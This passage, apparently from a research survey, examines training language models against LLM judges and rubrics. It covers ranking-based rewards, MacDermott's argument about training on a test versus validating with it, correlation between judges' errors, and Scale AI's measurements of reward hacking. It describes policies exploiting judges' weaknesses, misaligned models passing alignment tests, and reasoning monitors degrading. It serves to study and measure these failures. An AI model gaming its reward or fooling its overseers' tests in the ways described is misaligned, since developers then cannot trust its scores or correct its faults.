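GOPO generally wins somewhat more than half of its comparisons. The advantage was steadiest for the largest summariser, which won between 52% and 61% of comparisons at every step and temperature tested. On chat, a policy of the same size won only 46% of comparisons at step 50 and 47% at step 150. These chat results contradict Choi and colleagues' own claim that a GOPO policy is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops.

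Because GPT-5 is unrelated to the reward models, these wins are unlikely to reflect quirks of Skywork alone. But an answer can win on coherence, complexity and verbosity while losing on correctness. Both policies also trained against the same reward model, so both may have learned to exploit the same weaknesses. Comparing them shows which is better, but it doesn't show whether either improved on the model it started from.

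The IFEval benchmark measured instruction following, using a program to check such things as whether an answer avoids commas. This is the most independent of the three measurements, because the program has no connection with the reward model, but it is also the least informative. The best checkpoints of both methods scored between about 0.779 and 0.785 on 571 prompts, a range of three or four prompts, and choosing each method's best checkpoint by its test score favours checkpoints that scored well by luck. GOPO's best checkpoints did come earlier in training.

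GOPO's speed may come partly from its larger advantages. Their average square is 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1)) for a group of G rollouts, whereas GRPO's is always 1. For a group of eight, this is 1.71, which makes GOPO's root-mean-square advantage about 31% larger. Larger advantages mean larger steps with a simple optimiser, and they weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward even with one that rescales its gradients, such as Adam. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that GOPO policies drift faster from their starting point, and they stopped training the larger models early for this reason. Dividing GOPO's advantages by 1.31 would show how much of the benefit comes from ranking itself.

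### Other ways to get a ranking

GOPO ranks answers by the scores a reward model gave each one separately. Niu and colleagues' Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR) can do the same, but it works best with a reward model that reads several answers together and outputs their order. This model handles four answers at a time, because the number of possible orders rises from 24 for four answers to 40,320 for eight. A group of eight is therefore split into two groups of four, and the top answer in a weak group counts as much as the top answer in a strong one until other information separates them.

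Where no program can check the answers, RLRR's reward depends only on the rank:

reward = (lowest rank − rank) / (lowest rank − 1)

Three answers ranked from best to worst get rewards of 1, ½ and 0, the same as their win rates under a consistent pairwise judge. The resulting advantages differ from GOPO's only in size.

Where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, RLRR adds a small bonus to the usual 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

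reward = correctness + 0.1 × tanh(lowest rank / rank − 1)

In a group of eight, the best answer gets a bonus of 0.100, the second 0.0995, the fourth 0.076 and the last 0. The formula barely separates the top two answers, although Niu and colleagues describe it as a strong incentive for top ranks. If some answers are right and others wrong, correctness determines most of the update. If all eight are right, only the bonuses differ, and GRPO divides these differences by their small standard deviation, so they affect the update as strongly as differences in correctness would. Every group can then contribute to training, whereas only 48% did with the correctness check alone.

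*SERL* (Self-Examining Reinforcement Learning; Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds its ranking from pairwise comparisons, with the policy itself as the judge. For each prompt, the policy writes four answers and compares every pair four times, twice in each order. An answer's reward grows with the number of comparisons it wins.

This is a form of the Copeland method, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how many one-to-one contests they win. Under the strict rule, the answer that won most of a pair's four comparisons would get a single win. SERL counts every comparison, so an answer that wins three of the four gets three wins and its opponent gets one.

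Counting wins also works when verdicts contradict each other. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while all three beat D. No ranking fits all of these verdicts, but the win counts are 2, 2, 2 and 0. GRPO then gives advantages of +0.58 to A, B and C and −1.73 to D, which fits the verdicts reasonably well.

Pairwise ranking requires many comparisons because G answers form G(G − 1)/2 pairs. For a group of eight, the number of calls to the judge or reward model is as follows:

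| Method | Calls |
|---|---|
| RLRR's ranking model, four answers at a time | 2 |
| Separate scores, then sorting | 8 |
| Every pair once | 28 |
| Every pair in both orders | 56 |
| Every pair four times, as in SERL | 112 |

A group of four in SERL needs 24 comparisons, and the judge is instructed to reason step by step before each verdict. A group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, would need 2,016 comparisons, or 4,032 in both orders. A sorting algorithm such as merge sort can order eight answers in at most 17 comparisons, but it relies on consistent verdicts, so one wrong verdict can misplace several answers.

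Reading answers together can take less computing time than scoring them one by one. Niu and colleagues estimate that 100 training steps took 79.1 GPU-hours with the ranking model, 85.5 with a model that scores answers singly, and 72.8 with the correctness check alone.

### Gains from RLRR

For open-ended writing, Niu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 policy with 1.7 billion parameters and tested it on WritingBench. The benchmark's critic model scored the results but did not supply the reward.

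| Source of the reward | Raw scores | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM, another existing reward model | 73.12 | 74.71 |
| RLRR's ranking model | – | 81.33 |

Converting the same reward model's scores to ranks gained 0.8 points in one case and 1.6 in the other. Changing the reward model gained another 6.6. Most of the large improvement therefore came from the new reward model, whose preferences may be closer to the critic's. Human readers, or a second judge unrelated to either, could determine whether the writing improved or the reward model and critic merely share preferences.

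In mathematics, the test and the reward both check whether the final answer is right. The overlap matters less here, because a right answer is close to what developers want and the test problems are new. On average over eight benchmarks, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 53.4% with GRPO and 55.4% with RLRR, and one with eight billion scored 62.9% with GRPO and 65.9% with RLRR.

A control experiment suggests that the ranking model accounts for only part of RLRR's gain over GRPO. Niu and colleagues placed right answers above wrong ones but otherwise ordered them at random. The average across four benchmarks was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with the random order and 38.0% with the ranking model. The random order thus produced about 70% of the gain without any judgment of quality. That part may come from another RLRR rule, which almost removes the penalty on right answers. When every answer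 in a group is right, training then reinforces some of them and discourages hardly any.

The benefit also depends on group size. RLRR scored 1.0 point higher than GRPO with groups of eight, but both averaged 55.4% with groups of 16. Larger groups more often contain both right and wrong answers, so the ranking adds less.

### Gains from a policy that judges itself

Ou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for a few dozen steps, then had GPT-4o compare the trained and untrained models' answers to 300 prompts. To reduce position bias, they had GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders and counted the pair as a tie if the verdict changed.

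| Task | SERL wins | Ties | SERL loses | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 120 | 137 | 43 | 62.8% |
| Stories | 78 | 213 | 9 | 61.5% |

GPT-4o had to choose a winner each time, so every tie means its choice depended on the order of the stories. This happened with 71% of the story pairs. Of the 87 pairs where its choice stayed the same, SERL won 78, far more than chance would explain.

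GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B are separate models, but they judged by the same criteria. An appendix to the extended version of the paper, *SERL* (2025), includes the training judge's instructions for summaries, which list factuality, conciseness, objectivity and helpfulness. A sample GPT-4o verdict there goes through the same four criteria in turn. The evaluation signal is therefore only partly held out. The result shows that a different model applying the same criteria also prefers the new answers, but it can't detect faults that the criteria don't cover.

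Length may also have helped the trained policy, whose summaries were about 12% longer and stories about 21% longer. Ou and colleagues repeated the summary comparison with GPT-4 Turbo and found similar results, but both judges are OpenAI models and may well share a bias toward longer answers.

AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general questions with GPT-4 as the judge, is better evidence. It uses its own prompts, and the policy's answers to them were slightly shorter after training. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. This supports a real increase in how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's answers, though a model's preference is not a check of quality.

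### Faults that a ranking keeps

If the judge prefers a flaw, the flawed answer ranks first. Corbitt's policy gave every story the same headline, which had a predicted score of around 180 and would also have won its group under GOPO. Ranks do limit how much one group can change the policy, because the winner gets +2 however much the judge overrates it. This may slow the learning of a trick, but an answer that wins group after group still becomes more likely.

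The judge in SERL's tests favours long answers, so Ou and colleagues count a comparison only if the two lengths differ by less than about 20%, and they give a shorter winner more credit. Without this rule, summaries grew past 1,000 tokens within a few steps, compared with about 600 with it. Ranking alone did not stop the growth; the researchers had to know about the bias and write a rule against it. Policies have also learned to fool pairwise judges, so asking for comparisons instead of scores is no safeguard.

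Training a judge to be consistent doesn't necessarily make it accurate. SERL rewards each verdict that agrees with the overall ranking and penalises each one that disagrees, and the share of agreeing verdicts rose to about 80%. The final policy was worse without this reward, so greater consistency was useful. But a judge that always picks the longer answer is also perfectly consistent, so the reward would not correct that bias.

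A rank also doesn't show whether all the answers were bad. Like GRPO, GOPO reinforces the best of eight poor answers as strongly as the best of eight excellent ones. Developers using GOPO can still log the original scores and see that they are low, but a pairwise judge doesn't produce such scores.

RLRR has a partial remedy for tasks with a correctness check. It ranks every right answer above every wrong one, then caps a wrong answer's advantage at +0.001. If all eight answers are wrong, the policy moves away from the worst without moving noticeably towards the best. Essays have no such check, but a developer could add a fixed, acceptable answer to each ranking and skip any group whose rollouts all rank below it. This would still depend on the judge recognising when the fixed answer is better.

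## One test, two uses: training on it or validating with it

Developers can make a test part of the reward, so that training pushes the policy to pass, or they can run it on the finished policy and discard the policy if it fails. Matt MacDermott argued in March 2025 that these uses are different in kind, although both end with a policy that passes and validation can therefore look like a slower, gentler form of training. His scenario concerns *aligned* models, which reliably behave as their developers intend, but the arithmetic works for any quality that a test measures imperfectly.

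A developer has a list of ideas for training a model, and 10% of the ideas would produce an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A misaligned model that fails can be made to pass with a small change to its parameters that leaves it misaligned.

### What each use produces

Suppose the developer could try 1,000 ideas.

| | Models | Pass | Fail |
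|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 900 | 90 | 810 |

A developer who validates keeps only models that pass. Of the 180 that pass, 90 are aligned, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since 18% of models pass, it takes about 5.6 attempts on average to get a passing model.

A developer who trains on the test adds a penalty for failing it. The penalty changes the 810 misaligned and 10 aligned models that failed just enough for them to pass. All 1,000 models now pass, and 100 are aligned. The developer gets a passing model on the first attempt, but that model is no more likely to be aligned than an untested one.

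MacDermott offers this 10% as the likely result and not as a proof, because nobody can be sure what route training takes through the parameters. The 50% does follow from the assumptions, by Bayes' rule:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

Before the test, the odds that the model is aligned are 1 to 9. Aligned models pass with probability 0.9 and misaligned models with probability 0.1, so a pass multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and makes them even. Training on the test makes every model pass, including the misaligned ones. The ratio then falls to 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 9 after a pass.

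Validation selects among models that the test did not influence. Whether such a model passes depends partly on whether it is aligned, so a pass is evidence of alignment. Training on the test makes the model pass in the easiest way, which in this scenario does not involve becoming aligned. MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker to give money to. Someone who asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence will probably find one, but announcing the sentence on a poster will attract people who have looked up the translation.

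### Weaker tests and rarer successes

The 50% figure depends on the test being fairly good and success being fairly common. The table varies both but keeps the pass rate for aligned models at 90%.

| Ideas that work | Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 45% | 18% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 10% | 8% | 9.3 |
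| 1% | 45% | 2% | 2.2 |

MacDermott accepts that validation achieves little in the last case, where aligned models pass only twice as often as misaligned ones. The developer also gets a passing model quickly and may mistake this for success. If only 1% of ideas work, a test must be right 99% of the time on both aligned and misaligned models for half of the passing models to be aligned.

The scenario also assumes that ideas succeed or fail independently. Real ideas probably succeed or fail together, because the same people think of them and because the problem may be easy or hard. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get a pass even if no ideas work, after ten attempts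 on average, and that model will always be misaligned. Overall, the chance that the passing model is aligned falls to 35%. If ten models have failed and the eleventh passes, the chance is only 19%, because ten failures make it much more likely that no ideas work. Developers who report a pass should therefore also report how many models failed before it.

### When repeated validation becomes optimisation

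Retrying doesn't weaken the test, however many models fail first, as long as each attempt uses an independent idea that gives the model a new chance of being aligned. Suppose the developer instead keeps one model and repeats only a superficial last stage of training, which changes the model's test results but not whether it is aligned. After 20 tries, an aligned model will almost certainly have passed at least once, and so will 88% of misaligned ones. A pass then raises the chance that the model is aligned only from 10% to 11%.

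Developers usually look at the validation scores, adjust the idea that did best and try again, aiming for the highest score they can get. Like an evolutionary algorithm, this search is guided by the test, and with enough attempts it would find the same loopholes as direct training. But it is much slower, because a training run like *DeepSeekMath*'s grades millions of answers, each of which can move the policy towards a higher score, while validation yields one result per finished model. MacDermott grants that people can overfit to validation data but considers this a far smaller problem in practice.

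Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to limit the damage. One of their arguments is that if the results so far fit into k bits, the developer has seen one of at most 2ᵏ possible histories of results, so the risk that the next analysis misleads grows by at most that factor. Ten pass-or-fail results allow 1,024 histories, so a risk of one in a million becomes at most about one in a thousand. Ten scores with three decimal places allow around 10³⁰ histories, which makes the guarantee worthless. A developer who needs to reuse a test should therefore look at as little of its output as possible. The paper's Thresholdout algorithm limits the output automatically. If a result on the training data also holds on the held-out data, the algorithm only confirms that it does. Otherwise, it returns a deliberately noisy figure.

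This protects against overfitting to particular held-out examples, but not against a fault in the judge. If the judge overrates assurances, a developer who uses it to tune the training recipe will gradually favour recipes that produce assurances, even with fresh prompts each time.

### The same choice with a judge's reward

An LLM judge usually passes or fails a single answer. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones (its *false-positive rate*). If a developer samples answers and shows users only those the judge accepts, half of the answers users see are good.

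If the policy instead trains on the judge's verdicts, GRPO reinforces every accepted answer, good or bad. Policies learn patterns that apply to many prompts. A sentence claiming that someone double-checked the figures fits almost any answer, whereas a correct answer has to be worked out anew each time. The trick is therefore easier to learn, and the share of good answers can end up well below half. If the policy could adjust the probability of each answer separately, and nothing it learned on one prompt carried over to another, the share would be about half, the same as with filtering.

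How much developers lose by training on a test depends on how closely the test matches what they want. Some rubric items are exact requirements. If a reply must stay under 200 words, the easiest way to pass is to write a short reply, so developers lose little by training on that item. An item such as "supports its claims with evidence" is only a sign of quality, and a policy can learn to write sentences that look like evidence. An overall quality metric has the same weakness on a larger scale. Developers often lose the most by training on a safety score, because it stands for failures that may be rare and serious.

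*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable verifiers, distinguishes a judge's errors from errors in the specification and notes that a better judge reduces only the first kind. A held-out judge that reads the training judge's rubric has the same limit, since it inherits any errors in that rubric.

### The case for training on the test

MacDermott's comparison assumes that 10% of models are aligned whether the developer trains on the test or validates with it. A published reply drops this assumption. Bayes' rule applies to both uses, but training on the test makes a pass less informative and may also make aligned models more common. If training raises the aligned share from 10% to 60%, it beats validation even though every model now passes and a pass is no longer informative. The developer also gets this result on the first attempt. If aligned models still pass three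 times as often as misaligned ones after training, an aligned share of 25% is enough to match validation.

Such a rise is plausible if the signal acts before the model is capable enough to get around the test, and if behaviour learned early tends to last. The reply also suggests using a good test on trial runs to learn which training ideas are bad, then using the best remaining ideas in the full-scale run. This makes more use of a failed model than discarding it and training another.

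Withholding the test also has a downside. In MacDermott's scenario, a developer who can afford three runs has a 45% chance of getting a model that passes, and a 22% chance of getting one that is also aligned. If each run is very expensive, the organisation may lose patience and release a model that failed.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* addresses the question for monitors that read a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and for proxies in general. Its main argument is that developers already train on proxies, including human ratings, example answers and the verdicts of judges that apply written principles. The post describes the resulting models as mostly helpful and honest, with exceptions such as careless work and reward hacking in agent tasks. On this view, developers can't avoid training on proxies and can only choose which ones to use. The training runs in *Reward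 Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly fit this view, since real improvement and exploitation of the judge's errors grew together.

The post also argues that fooling several strong and varied tests at once may be hard for a policy, perhaps harder than behaving well. Developers can also respond to a failure without penalising it, either by repairing the task that made cheating possible or by working out which principle the policy broke and training it to apply that principle. Both responses give the policy less incentive to hide the fault than a penalty would.

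Finally, according to the post, a held-out test is probably less essential here than in ordinary machine learning. Parents don't usually avoid teaching a child how to behave in a situation just so they can test the child on it later.

### Why some test still has to stay out

The weak point of this case is that a developer who has trained on the only test cannot tell whether the share of aligned models has risen. Every model passes whether the share is now 60% or still 10%, so the developer needs another test to distinguish the two.

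When a fault disappears from a test that developers trained on, the policy may have stopped committing it, or the test may have stopped detecting it. For example, training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can make that monitor less informative. Developers have to show that this has not happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster quoted in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, therefore insists on at least one test that developers never train on, and on keeping anything remotely similar out of training too.

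The comparison with parents is weaker than it looks, because parents get held-out evidence without planning for it, from teachers and neighbours who see the child in many situations the parents never rehearsed. Developers have to set that evidence aside on purpose.

The disagreement is narrower than the opening positions suggest, because advocates of training on proxies also want to keep some back for evaluation. They would accept evaluation signals that are more similar to the training signals if that let them train on more of the good signals. Whether this trade is sensible depends on how often the training and evaluation signals fail together.

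### How often two judges make the same mistake

Suppose a training judge and a held-out judge each wrongly accept 10% of bad answers. After training, most of the remaining bad answers are ones the training judge accepts. The share of these that the held-out judge also accepts is 0.1 + 0.9 × the correlation between the two judges' errors on bad answers.

| Correlation between errors | Answers that fooled the training judge and also fool the held-out judge |
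|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.21 | 29% |
| 0.56 | 60% |
| 1 | 100% |

The two middle correlations are measured averages from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which LLM judges picked the better of two answers where the right choice was known. The main panel's ten judges were five small open-weight models, each used with two prompt styles. Their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21, so the panel carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. The table applies these figures to a different task, so it is a guide to the size of the problem rather than a forecast.

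Taking the held-out judge from another company made little difference in this experiment. Errors of frontier models from different providers correlated at 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find more shared errors among models from the same developer, so using another company's model may still help in other settings. Both studies found that more accurate models share more of their errors. A frontier model and a small open-weight model had an error correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A developer may therefore have to choose between an accurate held-out judge and an independent one.

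Larger panels don't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Changing the type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges' errors were correlated with those of a different kind of model, built for making decisions.

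These figures come from answers that no policy had optimised against the judges. Training can change them. In one model and one environment, *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that a held-out measure sometimes became less useful when training used a different one. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted labels to find the mistakes the judges share. Developers who want to rely on a held-out judge after training should draw that set from the trained policy's answers and have people label it.

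### The best measure need not be the best reward

Developers who have two tests must also decide which one to train on. The more accurate test may not be the better reward, even though its lower error rate is a reason to choose it.

A small open experiment from 2026 illustrates this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on 100 school mathematics problems using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. The reward depended on an *extractor*, a rule that finds the policy's final answer in its text. The lenient extractor could accept the right number anywhere in the working, another took the last number in the text, and the strict one read only a number inside the tags specified in the prompt.

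| Reward | How faithfully the extractor finds the final answer | Accuracy after training, most likely answer | Accuracy after training, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.46 | 0.265 |
| Lenient | 0.813 | 0.46 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.938 | 0.32 | 0.325 |
| Strict tags | 0.473 | 0.48 | 0.282 |

The first column of figures is an F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly extracted answers and equals 1 for a perfect extractor. It comes from 500 answers in which Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, had identified the final answer. The accuracies in the next column are also based on Haiku's judgments. The last column uses the last-number extractor, which favors the policy trained on it.

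The most faithful extractor produced the worst policy in one comparison and the second-best in the other. This evidence is thin because the author trained each policy once and used only 50 test problems for the Haiku comparison. The gap there between 0.46 and 0.32 is seven answers, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.10. With sampled answers, training on the last number did improve on the untrained model. The experiment is a possible counterexample to the idea that the most faithful measure always makes the best reward, but it doesn't show that faithful measures make bad rewards.

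The same experiment shows more clearly how a reward can mislead when used as a measure. Under the strict extractor, the policy's measured accuracy rose from 0.10 to 0.27 during training, while the share of answers with the requested tags rose from 42% to 89%. Much of the apparent improvement in mathematics therefore probably came from better formatting.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, provide much stronger evidence from GRPO runs on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics. They measured how well each training judge agreed with three expensive reference judges, then had the same reference judges score the trained policies. Higher agreement did not reliably predict which training judge would produce the better policy. On one set of medical questions, an eight-billion-parameter policy scored 0.37 after training with gpt-oss-20b and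 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20, although gpt-oss-20b agreed more closely with the reference judges.

On a harder set, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same agreement score of about 0.76 as judges, but training with them gave different results. Training with Gemma 4 26B produced a policy that scored 0.34, as good as the result from a larger Gemma judge with an agreement score of 0.83. Training with Qwen3 8B, the same model the policy started from, left the policy worse than before training. Accuracy still mattered at the bottom of the range. LFM2 24B, the weakest of these judges, had an agreement score of 0.54 and produced low-scoring policies, and the smallest policy fell well below its untrained score.

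One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy measures only whether a judge puts answers in the right order, while training also depends on how far apart it scores them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning is slow if a reward barely separates the answers a policy is likely to give, even if the order is always right. The minimum training time in its theorem grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance. Suppose two judges order three answers correctly, but one scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 and the other 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The first judge's scores have 1/1,600 of the variance, so the minimum training time is about 12 times longer.

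The theorem covers plain policy gradients, which don't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does. That division would turn both sets of scores into the same advantages. Razin and colleagues nevertheless report that the theorem's implications hold in practice for methods such as GRPO. They also prove that the best reward model depends on the policy being trained. A judge may separate a weak policy's answers well but barely distinguish between a strong policy's answers, so accuracy on a fixed set of answers can't determine which judge will be best for training.

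A test's accuracy on a fixed set is also a poor guide to its accuracy on the unusual rollouts that training pushes the policy towards, as *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out. A test used only for measurement also has to score such rollouts, but the policy isn't trained on its errors, so they don't multiply.

Cost is another practical reason to use different judges for training and validation. On a sample of medical questions, Plesner and colleagues estimated that grading 1,000 tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of their reference judges, and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. They never trained a policy with a reference judge because it was too expensive, so the more accurate judges might also have provided better rewards. But across their datasets, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average within about one point out of 100 of those trained with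 the best training judge they tested. They picked Gemma after seeing the results, so this comparison somewhat overstates how well it did.

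## Rubric rewards checked by judges that never train the model

In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which reports an experiment where one judge's scores train a policy and a separate panel of judges only evaluates it. They distinguish two faults in a rubric reward. The training judge may credit an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. A more accurate judge reduces wrong credits but not omissions from the rubric.

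### The training runs and the panel

Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or science questions, sampling 16 answers to each. The questions came from RubricHub, a public dataset in which language models wrote a rubric for every question. The medical rubrics average about 26 weighted criteria. A criterion might require a particular fact, a list of at least three symptoms, or advice to see a doctor.

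The training judge reads the answer and the whole rubric, then marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weighted share of criteria it credits:

reward = total weight of the criteria marked as met / total weight of all criteria

Each subject had two runs, four in total. One used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as a weak training judge, and the other used gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment, as a strong one.

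The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These models graded saved versions of the policy on 300 prompts and never supplied reward. They received the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judges, so this part of the test held out only the judges.

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each candidate judge with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained policy.

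| Share of all criteria | GPT-4o-mini, medicine | GPT-4o-mini, science | gpt-oss-120b, medicine | gpt-oss-120b, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with the panel | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Judge wrongly credits | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Judge wrongly refuses | 6.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 2.4% |

These percentages understate how often the judge gives wrong credit, because it can wrongly credit only criteria that the answer fails. The panel awarded the untrained policy only about a quarter of the available weight in medicine and 30% in science. GPT-4o-mini therefore credited roughly one in seven unmet criteria in medicine and more than one in four in science.

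### The exploitation rate

The reward could rise because the answers improve or because the training judge wrongly credits more criteria. To separate these causes, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge newly credited as training went on. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these criteria that all three panel judges reject.

Suppose a patient asks about a new blood-pressure tablet, and the training judge grades the policy's answers at two successive checkpoints.

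| Criterion | Weight | Credited at first checkpoint | Credited at second checkpoint | Panel judges that credit it at the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the two most common side effects | 3 | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Says when to seek urgent care | 3 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Explains why stopping suddenly is dangerous | 2 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Lists three foods to avoid, with a reason for each | 1 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
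| Recommends measuring blood pressure at home | 1 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |

The reward rises from 0.3 to 1.0. The training judge credited four new criteria, and every panel judge rejected two of them, so the exploitation rate is 50%. The last criterion doesn't count as exploited because one panel judge accepted it. By the panel's majority vote, the second answer scores 0.6, so a little under half of the rise in reward is real.

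### Results with a weak and a strong judge

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Some of this would occur even if the policy learned nothing about the judge, because answers vary from one checkpoint to the next and an inaccurate judge credits some of the new ones by mistake. For GPT-4o-mini in medicine, the error figures above imply that about 10 of every 28 credits (36%) were wrong before training, which is close to the 39% at which the exploitation rate started. This suggests that in medicine the judge's ordinary errors set the initial level, and that the climb to 65% came from training. The same rough calculation gives 43% in science, well below the observed starting rate of 63%, so it doesn't explain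 every starting point.

The policy also got better at meeting the criteria. When it was trained with the weak judge, its reward from the panel in medicine rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 at step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The training judge's reward was highest at the final checkpoint, so a developer who watched only that reward would have had no reason to stop earlier.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, showed a similar pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues used 1,000 of its conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. HealthBench uses different prompts, different criteria and a different judge, so its agreement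 with the panel is better evidence than another score on RubricHub's criteria would be. The fall is small, though, and comes from a single run.

Larger policies had the same problem. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Qwen2.5 policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned more reward from the panel than the smaller policy, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

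### How the training judge was fooled

For each criterion that the training judge credited and the whole panel rejected, GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence about the requirement the judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into three groups.

In one group, the judge accepted partial fulfilment of compound criteria. An answer in the blood-pressure example that lists three foods without giving reasons would fall into this group. In another group, the judge treated something implicit as stated. For example, it might credit an answer with explaining why stopping the tablets is dangerous when the answer only says not to stop. The remaining group is loose matching, where the judge accepted an answer that covers the right topic or a related concept but not the specific point.

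Clearer instructions may not help much. The grading prompt already required the judge to refuse credit if an answer missed any part of a criterion, except for items introduced by phrases such as "for example". Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would make partial fulfilment easier to see, but would not stop a judge from reading unstated content into an answer.

The sorting describes how the judge went wrong without explaining why it was vulnerable. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this criticism and studies why judges are vulnerable directly, by planting known biases in them.

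### Worse answers under a better judge

The strong judge kept the exploitation rate low, and the panel agreed with most of its new credits. Mahmoud and colleagues then had the three panel models compare the final medical policy from the strong-judge run with the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

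The judges without the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues showed them every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
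| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three models gave the trained policy a lower overall score, so the result doesn't depend on any one of them. Judge accuracy still affected how far the score fell. Across the four runs, the overall score fell in medicine by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31.

The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a warning, carry 90.2% of the weight, while those that require a fault to be absent, such as a false statement, carry 8.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

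During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These are easy to add, since much the same sentence about consulting a doctor fits almost any medical answer. Yet the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy's answers slightly lower for safety.

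The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more factual claims. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more wrong claims, but the proportion of claims that were wrong was about the same. The policy apparently made more mistakes because it made more claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't present them as proof that the rubric's imbalance caused the decline.

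The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, where the same policy's answers grew by only about two-thirds and the overall score without a rubric fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. HealthBench's own rubrics are also more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on absence criteria. When both kinds of judging produced a winner, they agreed on 58.5% of HealthBench prompts and 27.8% of RubricHub prompts.

### Judges without the rubric have criteria too

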